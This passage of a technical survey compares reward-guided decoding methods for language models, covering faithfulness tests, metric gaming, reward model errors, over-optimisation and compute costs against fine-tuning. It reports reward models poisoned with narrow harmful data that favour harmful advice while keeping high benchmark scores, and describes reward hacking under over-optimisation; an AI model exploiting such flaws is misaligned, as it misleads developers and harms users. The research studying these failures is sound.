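The advantage shrinks with newer models. Without guidance, Llama 3.2 Vision, whose preference training already included examples of accurate description, invented 5.8% of the objects it mentioned. MRGD at w = 0.5 reduced this to 4.8% at the same recall, without retraining the reward models. The precision reward picked the better caption in 82% of held-out pairs and 68% of pairs from another dataset. Expanding the training data with a preference dataset more than twice the size of the original mixture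 raised the share of invented objects from 5.3% to 7.8% at w = 0.5. The benchmarks count only objects, so they don't penalize a caption for getting the colour or number of frisbees wrong.

### Explanations

A model's explanation of its answer should be faithful to the decision behind it, but nobody can observe that decision directly. Li, Yan and He (2025), in *Drift*, therefore test whether the explanation changes when the input does. For the task of marking a student's answer, they delete an important clause and measure whether the new explanation moves away from the deleted content. For shorter texts, they insert or swap a word and count how often the explanation mentions the new one.

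Drift uses two experts. A classifier trained for the task determines the answer, and the decoder blocks every other label at the first step. A language model trained on explanations in the field then scores each new token together with the text before it. Using a method based on sequential Monte Carlo, the decoder keeps up to ten partial explanations and returns the one with the highest average score. Li and colleagues call the language model's score a lookahead reward, but it is computed from the tokens just written, without a rollout to the end.

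The next table gives the results with Llama 3 8B as the base model and 100 examples per dataset. For the four sets of student answers, it shows the average. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task | Accuracy: base | Expert alone | Drift | Faithfulness: base | Expert alone | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student answers | 35% | 66% | 75% | 0.032 | 0.081 | 0.066 |
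| SNLI | 49% | 76% | 69% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| MNLI | 57% | 76% | 77% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 47% | 70% | 73% | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Drift improves on the base model everywhere and takes only about a third more computing time than beam search (116 minutes against 88 on one set of student answers). Its advantage over the expert alone is smaller. Averaged over all seven datasets, the two have the same faithfulness score, 0.112, though Drift is 5 points more accurate. On SNLI, a score of 0.15 against 0.13 means that two more explanations in 100 mentioned the altered word.

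A weaker expert produced more faithful explanations by this measure. When Li and colleagues replaced the expert trained on marking student answers with one trained on general science questions, accuracy fell from 75% to 59%, but faithfulness rose from 0.066 to about 0.095. They take this as evidence that Drift doesn't need a specialist. The result could equally mean that the score depends on how much an explanation repeats the input, which has little to do with how well the model understands the task. Drift's explanations do repeat more of the input, with the share of single words that overlapped with the prompt rising from 0.11 to 0.45.

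These explanations are hard to call faithful to the model's decision, because in Drift the classifier makes the decision and the language model then justifies a label it was forced to output. The explanation may describe the student's answer accurately, but it can't include the classifier's reasons, since the language model has no access to them. Passing the deletion test shows only that an explanation depends on the input, so a plausible story composed afterwards could also pass.

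### Checking without an external expert

Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, do without a second model, like CoBa, but with a more elaborate check. Each candidate token gets the score

$$0.6\,\cos\big(h_v, \bar h\big) + 0.4\,P(v \mid s,x)$$

where $h_v$ is the base model's internal vector for the token, $\bar h$ is the average vector of the tokens accepted so far, and cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A token passes if it scores at least 0.4. Accepted tokens form segments, which get a second score. Token-Guard discards the worst segments, rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours in the middling ones, and assembles the rest into an answer. If the result still scores badly after another attempt, it returns "cannot answer".

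The cosine score compares the first token with the average vector of the source, but compares each later token only with the answer so far. For later tokens, it therefore measures whether the token fits the topic. With these weights, a token with a cosine above 0.67 passes even if its probability is almost zero. The segment score also includes a comparison with the source, but gives it a weight of only 0.2. A wrong date in an on-topic sentence could therefore pass every stage.

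Token-Guard's reported gains are large. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average F1 score over seven question-answering tests rose from 28.3 to 51.0, while the best competing method reached 34.7. With Qwen3-8B, it rose from 44.3 to 54.0. But F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so it only indirectly tests whether the model made something up. It rewards correct answers in the expected format and gives little credit to faithful answers worded differently. On two of the tests, removing Token-Guard's prompt, which tells the model to rely on the passage and specifies the answer's format, lowered the average F1 from 56.2 to 43.9. Removing the token check lowered it to 37.3.

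Token-Guard is slow even though it doesn't use an expert. Over four of the tests, Zhu and colleagues measured an average of 113 seconds and 12,100 tokens per question, compared with 10 seconds and 780 tokens for step-by-step reasoning. The self-check also depends on the quality of the model that performs it. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama on RAGTruth, a test with long source passages, Token-Guard scored 15.7 and step-by-step reasoning scored 32.7.

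### When the guide and the judge are related

Most of these studies guide the text with one automatic measure and grade it with similar ones, so their results are open to the same doubt as RAD's toxicity test. Wan and colleagues directly tested how far improvement on one metric carries over to others. They took the same ten beam-search summaries of each XSum article and used different metrics to choose among them.

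| Summary chosen by | BS-Fact | FactCC | DAE errors | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search's own ranking | 89.5 | 23.0 | 63.5% | 37.1 |
| BS-Fact | **90.2** | 22.1 | 56.3% | 38.0 |
| FactCC | 89.4 | **41.9** | 63.5% | 37.0 |
| DAE | 89.5 | 23.3 | **50.8%** | 37.3 |
| QuestEval | 89.6 | 23.1 | 60.4% | **41.2** |

QuestEval asks questions about the summary and the article and compares the answers. Each metric improves most when it is the one used to choose. Choosing by FactCC nearly doubles the FactCC score but leaves the other three unchanged, so a study that used FactCC both to choose and to evaluate would have reported a large gain in faithfulness. BS-Fact is a better guide, because choosing by it also removes about a ninth of the errors that DAE detects.

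None of the four metrics agrees closely with human judgements. On a set of human-labelled XSum summaries, their correlations with the labels ranged from 0.03 for DAE to 0.20 for BS-Fact. The weighted mix that Wan and colleagues used for ranking reached 0.31. Ranking by that mix raised FactCC, one of the metrics in the mix, from 23 to 40, but the share of summaries that people found free of errors rose only from 43.5% to 49.5%. Lookahead left FactCC almost unchanged, but people rated its summaries the most faithful.

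The choice of metric can decide which method wins. In the backtracking study, lookahead had the highest BS-Fact, the metric that guided it, on all three datasets, while CoBa-d had the highest AlignScore on all three. AlignScore may not be neutral either, because CoBa-d's distance test favours words close to the source. Liu and colleagues had no human ratings to show which method was more faithful.

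An evaluation with its own source of information is harder to game. MRGD's recall reward relies on an object detector that finds only 56% of the objects in COCO images, and 37% of the objects it reports are wrong. The benchmark grades captions against its own list of objects, so a caption that repeats the detector's mistakes scores lower on precision.

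## When the expert model is wrong

An expert model's mistakes change the text as easily as its correct judgements do. High accuracy on a standard test offers limited protection, because a reward model that compares finished responses well can still be a poor guide for writing them.

### Small errors and large weights

At β = 100, a score difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds between two tokens by 2.7, whether the difference is real or an error. If the scores of two equally good candidates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.014. About a third of the time, that error changes the odds by a factor of more than four. Errors that the candidates share cancel out, which is probably why RAD still worked.

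A small bias that recurs at every token adds up over a long text, as in Rohatgi and colleagues' example with random letters. Suppose an expert scores hedging words such as "perhaps" 0.01 too high, and the base model would use one at 2% of positions. At β = 100, that share rises to 5.3%, so a 100-token answer contains about five hedges instead of two. The answer then sounds evasive, even though no single word choice looks wrong.

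### Good rankings, poor guidance

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two scores, which also affects guidance. The test pairs are usually complete responses, but a token-level decoder compares unfinished ones, whose scores may be arbitrary. A decoder also chooses among many texts and favours those that the reward model overrates, which the test pairs may not include.

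Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured the gap between an expert's accuracy and that of the decoder's score, using experts that learn individual users' preferences. They first checked how often the decoder's whole score, which is the base model's log-probability plus the weighted reward at every token, ranked the preferred response higher. On a set of summary preferences, one expert was 77% accurate, but the decoder's score using it was right only 50% to 55% of the time. The base model's probabilities alone were right 62% to 65% of the time, so adding this expert made the ranking worse. With another method, LoRE, the expert was about 82% accurate and the decoder's score about 81%.

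Across the eight methods that had both accuracies, the Kendall correlation between the two was weak, at 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means both accuracies put the methods in the same order and 0 means no relation. With so few methods, this estimate is imprecise.

They then tested the writing by having the model write a title for a research paper from its abstract. ROUGE-1 measured how many words the title shared with the researcher's own. The table gives the results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the base model. The last column shows how often the expert scored the guided title above the unguided one.

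| Method | Expert's accuracy | Accuracy of the decoder's score | ROUGE-1 | Expert prefers guided title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | – | 45.5 | – |
| One reward model for all users | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| The same, averaging scores over tokens | 84.7% | 78.4% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| GenARM | 83.9% | 72.1% | 45.2 | 99.8% |
| LoRE (personal) | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF (personal) | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
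| User's past examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 | – |

With the expert that averages over tokens, the decoder scored best at recognising the real title, but its guided titles were the furthest from it. GenARM's expert scored nearly all of its guided titles above the unguided ones, although the guided titles were slightly less like the researchers' titles. An evaluation that also used this expert as the judge would therefore have reported an almost perfect result.

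LoRE and the shared reward model differ by 19 points in accuracy, yet their ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.03 points at all four base-model sizes. The decoder may therefore have written similar titles with either expert, which would make this a poor test of which is better. Titles are also short, and a good title can use different words from the original. Prompting with relevant examples from the user's past work gave a clearer result. It beat every guided method with base models of 3 billion parameters or more, though not with smaller ones.

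A better benchmark might make accuracy more informative. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both responses are good by general standards but only one meets the particular user's criteria. The best reward model they tested picked the right response at most 76% of the time. They then used six reward models to choose the best of 16 drafts, and a larger language model checked the chosen drafts against the user's criteria.

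Across six expert models, accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the quality of the drafts the models chose, compared with 0.09 for two earlier benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the result is weak support for their claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor. The least accurate model, with 1.8 billion parameters, came second at choosing drafts, and a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family came last.

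An expert can also work with one base model and fail with another. In their reward-shaping study, Wang and colleagues trained the value model for Controlled Decoding on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With rewards from the Skywork reward model, even weak guidance made the output worse. With a different reward model, UltraRM, the best setting raised the average reward by only 0.06, and doubling the training data didn't help. The same method had worked with Qwen3-8B. ARGS, which applies the Skywork model directly to unfinished text, raised Llama's average reward from −0.24 to 1.87. So the Skywork model could guide Llama, and the problem was probably the value model trained to predict its scores.

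Wang and colleagues suspect that the value model didn't generalise from its training prompts to the test prompts. They call the failure a fundamental limitation of the method in this setting. But Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues found the opposite order with 3-billion-parameter models in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). A version of Controlled Decoding was the strongest token-level method in their tests, and ARGS did badly. Both teams wrote their own version of Controlled Decoding, so neither result settles which approach is better in general.

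An expert model can have high overall accuracy and still be dangerous. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples. Afterward, they gave harmful advice the higher score in 86% to 97% of test pairs, including pairs on other subjects. Yet their overall scores fell by less than 5.5 points and stayed above that of an unmodified reward model built from Qwen. Many developers download reward models from public websites, and a general benchmark score might not reveal this damage.

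### Over-optimisation

Stronger guidance moves the output towards text that the expert scores highly. This mostly improves the text at first, but as the guidance gets stronger, it increasingly favours text that the expert overrates, so the reward keeps rising while quality stalls or falls.

The turning point appears in a made-up example where 99% of a base model's responses are sensible and 1% are nonsense. The sensible responses have quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the expert scores them correctly. The nonsense responses have a quality of 0, but the expert gives them a reward of 2. The table applies the exact rule for whole responses, first with these rewards and then with all rewards capped at 1.

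| β | Nonsense | Average quality | Nonsense, capped | Average quality, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.50 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.56 | 2% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.44 | 3% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 88% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.77 |

Best-of-N also gets worse with too many drafts, for the same reason as tree search. Average quality rises from 0.50 with one draft to 0.82 with eight, then falls to 0.52 with 64. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the expert gives nonsense a 2 or a 20 if the order stays the same. In guided decoding, a single extreme score can dominate.

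Wang and colleagues measured such a fall with ARGS and Qwen3-8B. They raised the guidance weight from 0.5 to 2, values much smaller than RAD's because the reward model's scores cover a much wider range than 0 to 1. They then had GPT-4 compare 300 guided responses with unguided ones. The average reward rose, but the share of guided responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones fell below 40%. A developer who tracked only the reward would miss this fall, but would notice the one in the original ARGS experiments, where too high a weight lowered the reward itself.

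*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested best-of-N with four general reward models, measuring how similar the chosen drafts were to users' own writing as the number of drafts grew from 1 to 64. On short news texts, similarity stayed within 0.005 of its starting value on a scale from 0 to 1. On scholarly texts and tweets it mostly fell, by up to 0.038, and only one of the four models produced any gain, of at most 0.009. A ranking model trained on personal preferences improved the results on all nine datasets, though gains levelled off at around 16 to 32 drafts on several of them. More drafts therefore helped when the expert suited the task. The general models may have chosen responses that most people would like but that were less typical of the user.

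A poor expert does more harm when the method optimises its score harder. Ma and colleagues also used their six reward models to train the base model by PPO with no KL penalty. Without a reward model, the base model scored 0.14 on the users' criteria. The best expert raised this to 0.23 with best-of-16 and 0.33 with PPO. The worst raised it to 0.18 with best-of-16 but lowered it to 0.08 with PPO. Choosing among sixteen drafts can't move the output very far, which limits both the gain and the damage.

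### Stopping early and distrusting unfamiliar text

The simplest remedy is to limit the strength of guidance. A developer tries several guidance weights, or several values of N, on a validation set and keeps the one that gives the best text. Quality must be measured by something other than the reward that guides decoding. Wang and colleagues chose the weight for their main experiments this way, taking the best result before over-optimisation began. A single setting is still a compromise, since it will be too strong for prompts where the expert is inaccurate and too weak for others.

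Pessimism adjusts the steering from one text to another. The decoder estimates how uncertain the expert is about each text and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the reward:

$$r_{\text{cautious}} = r - \kappa\,\sigma$$

Here σ is the uncertainty, which a developer might measure by how much several reward models disagree, and κ sets the degree of caution. Suppose a familiar kind of answer scores 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and a strange one scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3. With κ = 1, the familiar answer ranks higher, at 0.75 to 0.70. The KL penalty is a cruder form of the same idea, since it doesn't depend on the expert's uncertainty.

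Averaging several scores may achieve little if, unlike pessimism, it doesn't subtract a penalty for uncertainty. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each reward model four times with a random part of the network switched off and averaged the results. The averages were no better than the original scores at separating good answers from bad ones while treating equally good answers alike. Averaging removes random variation, but not mistakes that all the runs share. Pessimism also misses these mistakes, because the runs agree on them and the uncertainty looks small.

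### Reshaping the reward

Capping the reward also limits the damage, as the made-up example shows. If every reward lies between 0 and B, the exact rule keeps the output's KL divergence from the base model to at most βB. This is because the divergence equals β times the average reward of the guided responses, minus a nonnegative term, and the average reward is at most B. The bound holds however wrong the expert is, but it only limits how much the output changes, and even a small change can make the output worse.

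When Wang and colleagues capped ARGS's token scores at 5 or 2, the average reward fell, but GPT-4's ratings at high guidance weights improved. With the cap at 2, they saw no over-optimisation at any weight tested. But a cap gives all the best responses the same score. In one test with Controlled Decoding, capping lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, almost the same as the 2.95 without guidance.

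They therefore looked for the rewards between 0 and B that would serve the user best. Let $u(y)$ be the user's true rating of a response. If the designer raises the reward of $y$ slightly, the user's average rating changes at the rate

$$\beta\,\pi(y)\,\big(u(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\big)$$

where π is the guided model. The change is positive if $y$ is better than the guided model's average response and negative if it is worse. The best reward is therefore B for every response above that average and 0 for every response below it. Since changing the rewards also changes the average, the right threshold is the point where the two agree.

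In practice, the method estimates the threshold from ten samples for each prompt with Controlled Decoding, or from ten candidate tokens at each step with ARGS. It also replaces the jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve, so that a small error near the threshold doesn't flip the reward. The table shows average rewards for ARGS with and without shaping. The last column shows how often GPT-4 rated the shaped version at least as good as the unshaped one. SHP is a set of preferences from Reddit.

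| Base model and prompts | Unguided | ARGS | ARGS, shaped | GPT-4: shaped as good or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The gains are consistent but smaller than the last column suggests. That column counts ties as successes, so two equally good methods would score above 50%. Shaping also helped when a different reward model scored the output. With one Skywork model guiding decoding and another scoring the output, the score rose from 3.20 to 3.40. With UltraRM scoring the output, it rose only from −4.58 to −4.52, and UltraRM and the guiding model ranked 40% of response pairs differently.

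Wang and colleagues also added random noise to the reward, and shaped guidance performed almost as well. This is little evidence about the more dangerous case, in which the expert repeatedly overrates the same kind of text. The proof that a threshold is best assumes that the expert's scores are the user's true ratings. If the expert scores a bad response above the threshold, shaping rewards it as much as a good one.

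### Coarser scores

Reward models also give different scores to equally correct answers. Viswanathan and colleagues cite the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has several events. One Skywork model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3, Hsieh Su-wei −8.2 and Robert Farah −19.3, although all three won a title. Jack Sock, who didn't, got −18.8. Even at β = 0.5, guidance with these scores would multiply the odds of Djokovic over Hsieh by about 31.

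A reward model can rank answers accurately and still reward features unrelated to quality. If the noise in its scores is always less than half the gap between one level of quality and the next, it ranks every better answer above every worse one. But it still gives different scores to equally good answers, and a language model trained on these scores can learn whatever produces the difference.

One remedy is to replace the reward model's scores with a few whole-number grades. The method runs the model several times with parts of the network switched off to estimate the noise in each score, then gives the same grade to responses whose scores are probably close enough to count as equal. On a test with many equally good answers, grading raised the share of pairs of such answers that the Skywork model treated as equal from 42.4% to 52.5%, while its accuracy in separating good answers from bad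 ones fell only from 99.2% to 97.4%. Another reward model, GRM, improved from 41.4% to 78.5% on ties but fell from 97.0% to 82.6% on separating good answers from bad ones.

Viswanathan and colleagues tested the grades in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, 20% of the reward model's training pairs favoured hedged language over confident language. A language model trained on the raw scores learned to fill its answers with "possibly" and then got worse at the task. A model trained on the grades hedged less and kept more of its task performance.

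Of 24 comparisons with four ordinary reward models, ten showed a gain of more than one standard deviation and none showed a significant loss. The finding of no significant loss depends on wide error bars. In one case, average math accuracy fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of the three training runs failed. Some runs with raw scores also failed.

They didn't test guided decoding, where grades might work less well. Candidate tokens usually differ only slightly in reward, so many would get the same grade and the expert would have little influence. Estimating the noise would also require running the expert several times at every step. Best-of-N seems a better fit, since it could use the base model's probabilities to choose among drafts with the same grade.

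### A separate cost for harm

When one score covers both helpfulness and safety, a very helpful answer can make up for being harmful. Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA, the method that Chittepu and colleagues propose, uses a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm. It guides the text with

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)$$

and chooses λ so that the average cost stays within a set budget.

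Suppose the base model is equally likely to give two answers. The first has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the second has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. At β = 1 and with no safety term, the exact rule picks the first answer 73% of the time, for an average cost of 1.19. If the budget is 0.5, λ has to be 1/3, which makes the two answers equally likely. Setting λ to 1 would lower the first answer's probability to 12% and give up more helpfulness than the budget requires.

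λ is easy to find because the average cost never increases as λ rises. LARA samples responses to a small set of prompts, scores them with both models and searches for the smallest λ that meets the budget. Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using a limited sample, but the bound is too loose to be useful. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ up to 2 and β = 1, one term of the bound falls below 0.1 only with more than 600 billion responses per prompt.

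The experiments are more encouraging. With best-of-N and two 3-billion-parameter base models, the average cost met the budget at the chosen λ and exceeded it at lower values. When separate reward and cost models graded responses to 1,024 prompts, best-of-N with this λ had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods. The token-level methods were less helpful than the unguided model.

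When GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness well, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the grading models. They may be right, but the grading models come from the research group that made the preference data behind LARA's experts, so their scores may also reflect the same standard of harm as those experts' scores.

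The budget holds exactly only when the decoder samples whole responses from the reweighted distribution. Best-of-N approximates that distribution, and Chittepu and colleagues describe the chosen λ as a heuristic when it is used for token-level guidance. The prompts used to set λ also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Even then, the budget limits only the average cost, so a few responses can be very harmful if most are harmless. The cost is also only the cost model's score, so it leaves out any harm the cost model doesn't detect.

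## What guidance achieves and costs compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses the same kinds of reward model and preference data as guided decoding, so it inherits many of the same mistakes. RAD scored in the same range as PPO and Quark on toxicity, but the grading was uneven. Studies on preference data allow a closer comparison because one judge scores every method.

### Results on the same tasks

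Rashid and colleagues (2024) compared PARGS with PPO, DPO and best-of-10 on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR), HH-RLHF conversations, and UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions with rated answers. The table shows the average reward from a separate reward model over 100 prompts, plus or minus the standard error.

| Method | TL;DR, GPT-2 Large | HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B |
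|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| DPO (trained) | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO (trained) | 2.41 ± 0.23 | – | – |

PARGS matched PPO on TL;DR and beat DPO on two of the three tasks. But the DPO runs look weak. On UltraFeedback, DPO scored below the model it started from, which suggests a problem in training. On HH-RLHF, where DPO improved the model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's responses to PARGS's by 59% to 27%.

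Best-of-10 was the strongest method on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback by a wide margin, and it also beat PARGS on both with GPT-4 as the judge. Best-of-N needs no training beyond the reward model, so guided decoding has to offer some advantage over it as well as over fine-tuning.

Rashid and colleagues (2025) introduced FaRMA, whose expert scores the whole vocabulary in one pass, and measured the total time to generate all responses. They used 100 prompts for TL;DR and 50 for each of the other tasks. The base models were Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B and Zephyr-7B.

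| Method | TL;DR: reward | Minutes | HH-RLHF: reward | Minutes | UltraFeedback: reward | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.98 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.18 ± 0.12 | 2 | −1.62 ± 0.28 | 5 |
| ARGS | 1.46 ± 0.16 | 32 | 1.41 ± 0.18 | 26 | −1.35 ± 0.31 | 48 |
| PARGS | 1.56 ± 0.19 | 31 | 1.63 ± 0.17 | 31 | – | – |
| CARDS | 1.73 ± 0.16 | 17 | 1.92 ± 0.19 | 20 | – | – |
| FaRMA | 2.05 ± 0.15 | 5 | 1.80 ± 0.18 | 5 | −1.20 ± 0.21 | 11 |
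| DPO (trained) | 2.08 ± 0.18 | 2 | 1.73 ± 0.17 | 2 | −1.22 ± 0.29 | 5 |
| PPO (trained) | 2.05 ± 0.14 | 2 | 1.92 ± 0.22 | 2 | – | – |

FaRMA scores about the same as the trained models on all three tasks but takes a little over twice as long to generate text. On TL;DR, the standard errors are large enough that the true gap between FaRMA and DPO could be about 0.4 in either direction, which is more than a third of DPO's gain over the unguided model.

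The two papers also report different results for the older methods. With Llama 3.2 1B, DPO matches PPO on TL;DR, but PARGS, which had matched PPO a year earlier, does much worse. So the ranking depends heavily on the base model, the expert and how carefully each baseline was tuned.

### Larger base models

These base models had at most 7 billion parameters. GenARM, which guided a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model with a 7B expert, closed more than 70% of the gap to the DPO-trained version. *LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports closing all of it in the same setting. Its guided 70B model had a length-corrected win rate of 82.5% against the 7B Tulu model on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 82.0% for the DPO model. The difference amounts to about four of the 805 prompts, so the two models are effectively tied.

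LLMdoctor prompts the base model to be helpful and then to be unhelpful, and measures how much each token's log-probability changes between the two prompts. Tokens whose log-probability changes a lot get a positive reward in preferred responses and a negative reward in rejected responses, and the rest get zero. A small model learns from these rewards and then guides the large one as in GenARM. The training loss also ties the score of each prefix to the scores of its extensions.

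On 300 HH-RLHF prompts with LLaMA-7B, GPT-4o preferred LLMdoctor to DPO by 58% to 36%. LLMdoctor's score was 61% with ties counted as half, and it fell to 53% without the term that links prefixes. The paper gives margins of error of about 0.3 points, but sampling error for 300 prompts is closer to 3 points. LLMdoctor's lead over DPO is still clear with the larger error, but GenARM's lead of 50% to 45% in the same test could be due to chance.

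*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* reports that guiding as few as 20% of tokens lets Qwen3 base models match or surpass Qwen's own instruct models in several settings. This result doesn't compare guidance with fine-tuning on the same data, and instruct models are trained to do many things that tests of helpfulness or harmlessness don't measure. The value model was as large as the base model it guided, so this method saves little on training.

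### Is an expert cheaper to train?

Rashid and colleagues argue that a reward model takes fewer resources to train than PPO or DPO, even when it is as large as the base model. DPO has to keep a second model loaded during training and PPO two more, while a reward model needs none. Their training times for TL;DR don't support this for DPO, which took 150 minutes on one A40 GPU, while FaRMA's reward model took 70 minutes on four. The paper's table multiplies time by the number of GPUs, which gives 150 GPU-minutes for DPO and 280 for the reward model.

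| Task | FaRMA's expert, GPU-minutes | DPO, GPU-minutes | PPO, GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 280 (A40) | 150 (A40) | 106 (A100) |
| HH-RLHF | 440 (A40) | 152 (A40) | 116 (A100) |
| UltraFeedback | 356 (A100) | 223 (A100) | – |

Training FaRMA's expert took 1.6 to 2.9 times as much GPU time as DPO. The comparison isn't quite equal, because DPO used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, while the listed settings for FaRMA mention no similar technique. But most people who fine-tune a model can use LoRA. Training the expert with LoRA might also have taken less GPU time.

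The PPO figures are harder to interpret because an A100 does arithmetic about twice as fast as an A40, and because the PPO times don't appear to include training the reward model that PPO requires. The ordinary reward model for ARGS took 360 A40-minutes to train on TL;DR.

Guidance saves training compute when the expert is much smaller than the base model. Training a 7B expert takes roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of training a 70B model, and it can be done on hardware too small to train a 70B model. For people who have only that hardware, the difference in compute doesn't matter, because they can't fine-tune the large model.

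### The break-even point

Whatever guidance saves in training, it gives back a little with every token it generates. The number of tokens at which the two approaches have cost the same is

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{tune}} - C_{\text{expert}}}{c_{\text{extra}}}$$

where $C_{\text{tune}}$ is the cost of fine-tuning the base model, $C_{\text{expert}}$ is the cost of training the expert, and $c_{\text{extra}}$ is what guidance adds to each generated token. If the expert costs more to train, there is no saving to use up and fine-tuning is cheaper from the first token.

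FaRMA and DPO on TL;DR are a case of that kind. Whether FaRMA saves compute compared with PPO depends on whether a suitable reward model for PPO already exists. If an A100-minute counts as two A40-minutes, FaRMA takes 280 A40-minutes to train and PPO takes 212, plus 360 if the developer must also train its reward model. FaRMA therefore saves 292 A40-minutes if the reward model has to be trained, and nothing if it already exists. FaRMA takes 3 minutes longer to generate 100 summaries, or 0.03 minutes each, so if generation runs on one A40, the extra generation time cancels the saving after about 9,700 summaries.

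For other sizes, the calculation can use operation counts. It rests on these assumptions:

- A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, and a full backward pass takes four.
- Training an expert therefore takes six. DPO takes eight, because it also runs the frozen reference model, or about six with LoRA, which skips the gradients for the frozen weights.
- Both approaches train on 60,000 pairs of 500-token responses, three times over, which is 180 million tokens.
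- Each response in use is 500 tokens long. The count leaves out prompts, which add to both sides.

| Base model | Expert | Fine-tuning | Expert passes per token | Break-even, tokens | Break-even, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | DPO with LoRA | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | 7B | DPO, all weights | 1 | 180 million | 360,000 |
| 70B | 7B | DPO with LoRA | 1 | 4.9 billion | 9.7 million |
| 70B | 7B | DPO, all weights | 1 | 6.7 billion | 13 million |
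| 70B | 7B | DPO, all weights | 10 | 670 million | 1.3 million |

In the fourth row, for example, DPO takes 8 × 70 billion operations per training token and training the expert takes 6 × 7 billion, a difference of 518 billion. Guidance adds 14 billion operations per generated token, so the compute saved on each training token equals what guidance adds over 37 generated tokens.

A research group that wants a few thousand responses from a 70B model will never reach the break-even point, where guidance has used as much compute as fine-tuning would have, but a service that writes a million responses a day reaches it in about two weeks. In practice the point would come sooner, because operation counts leave out the time the two models spend waiting for each other. A developer who passes it can still switch to fine-tuning, for instance by training the base model on its own guided output, as Wan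 and colleagues did for summaries.

Using one expert in place of fine-tuning five 70B models saves a little over five times as much training as using it in place of fine-tuning one. The savings also grow if preferences shift every month, because each shift requires either fine-tuning the large model again or training the small one again.

### Changing the strength

Changing β can have an abrupt effect. When Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on summaries with ten candidates per token, the average reward was −0.02 at β = 0.5, 3.35 at 1, 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2, and 2.65 at 2.5. Most of the increase came between 0.5 and 1.

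The right setting also varies with the task. Rai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TARo*, trained a GenARM-style expert on correct and incorrect steps in mathematical solutions, then mixed its logits with the base model's:

$$z = (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\, z_{\text{expert}}$$

In one version, α is fixed at 0.5. In the proposed version, a small network called a router takes both sets of logits as input and sets α for each token. The router is trained on mathematics and general instructions to maximize the probability of each next token in the reference answers. MedXpertQA is a set of medical exam questions, and all figures are percentages.

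| Base model | Method | MATH500 | MedXpertQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unguided | 32.0 | 13.0 | 17.3 |
| | Expert alone (8B) | 47.2 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| | Fixed α = 0.5 | 49.2 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| | Router | 54.4 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Unguided | 60.8 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| | Expert alone (0.5B) | 24.2 | 8.0 | 4.5 |
| | Fixed α = 0.5 | 56.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 |
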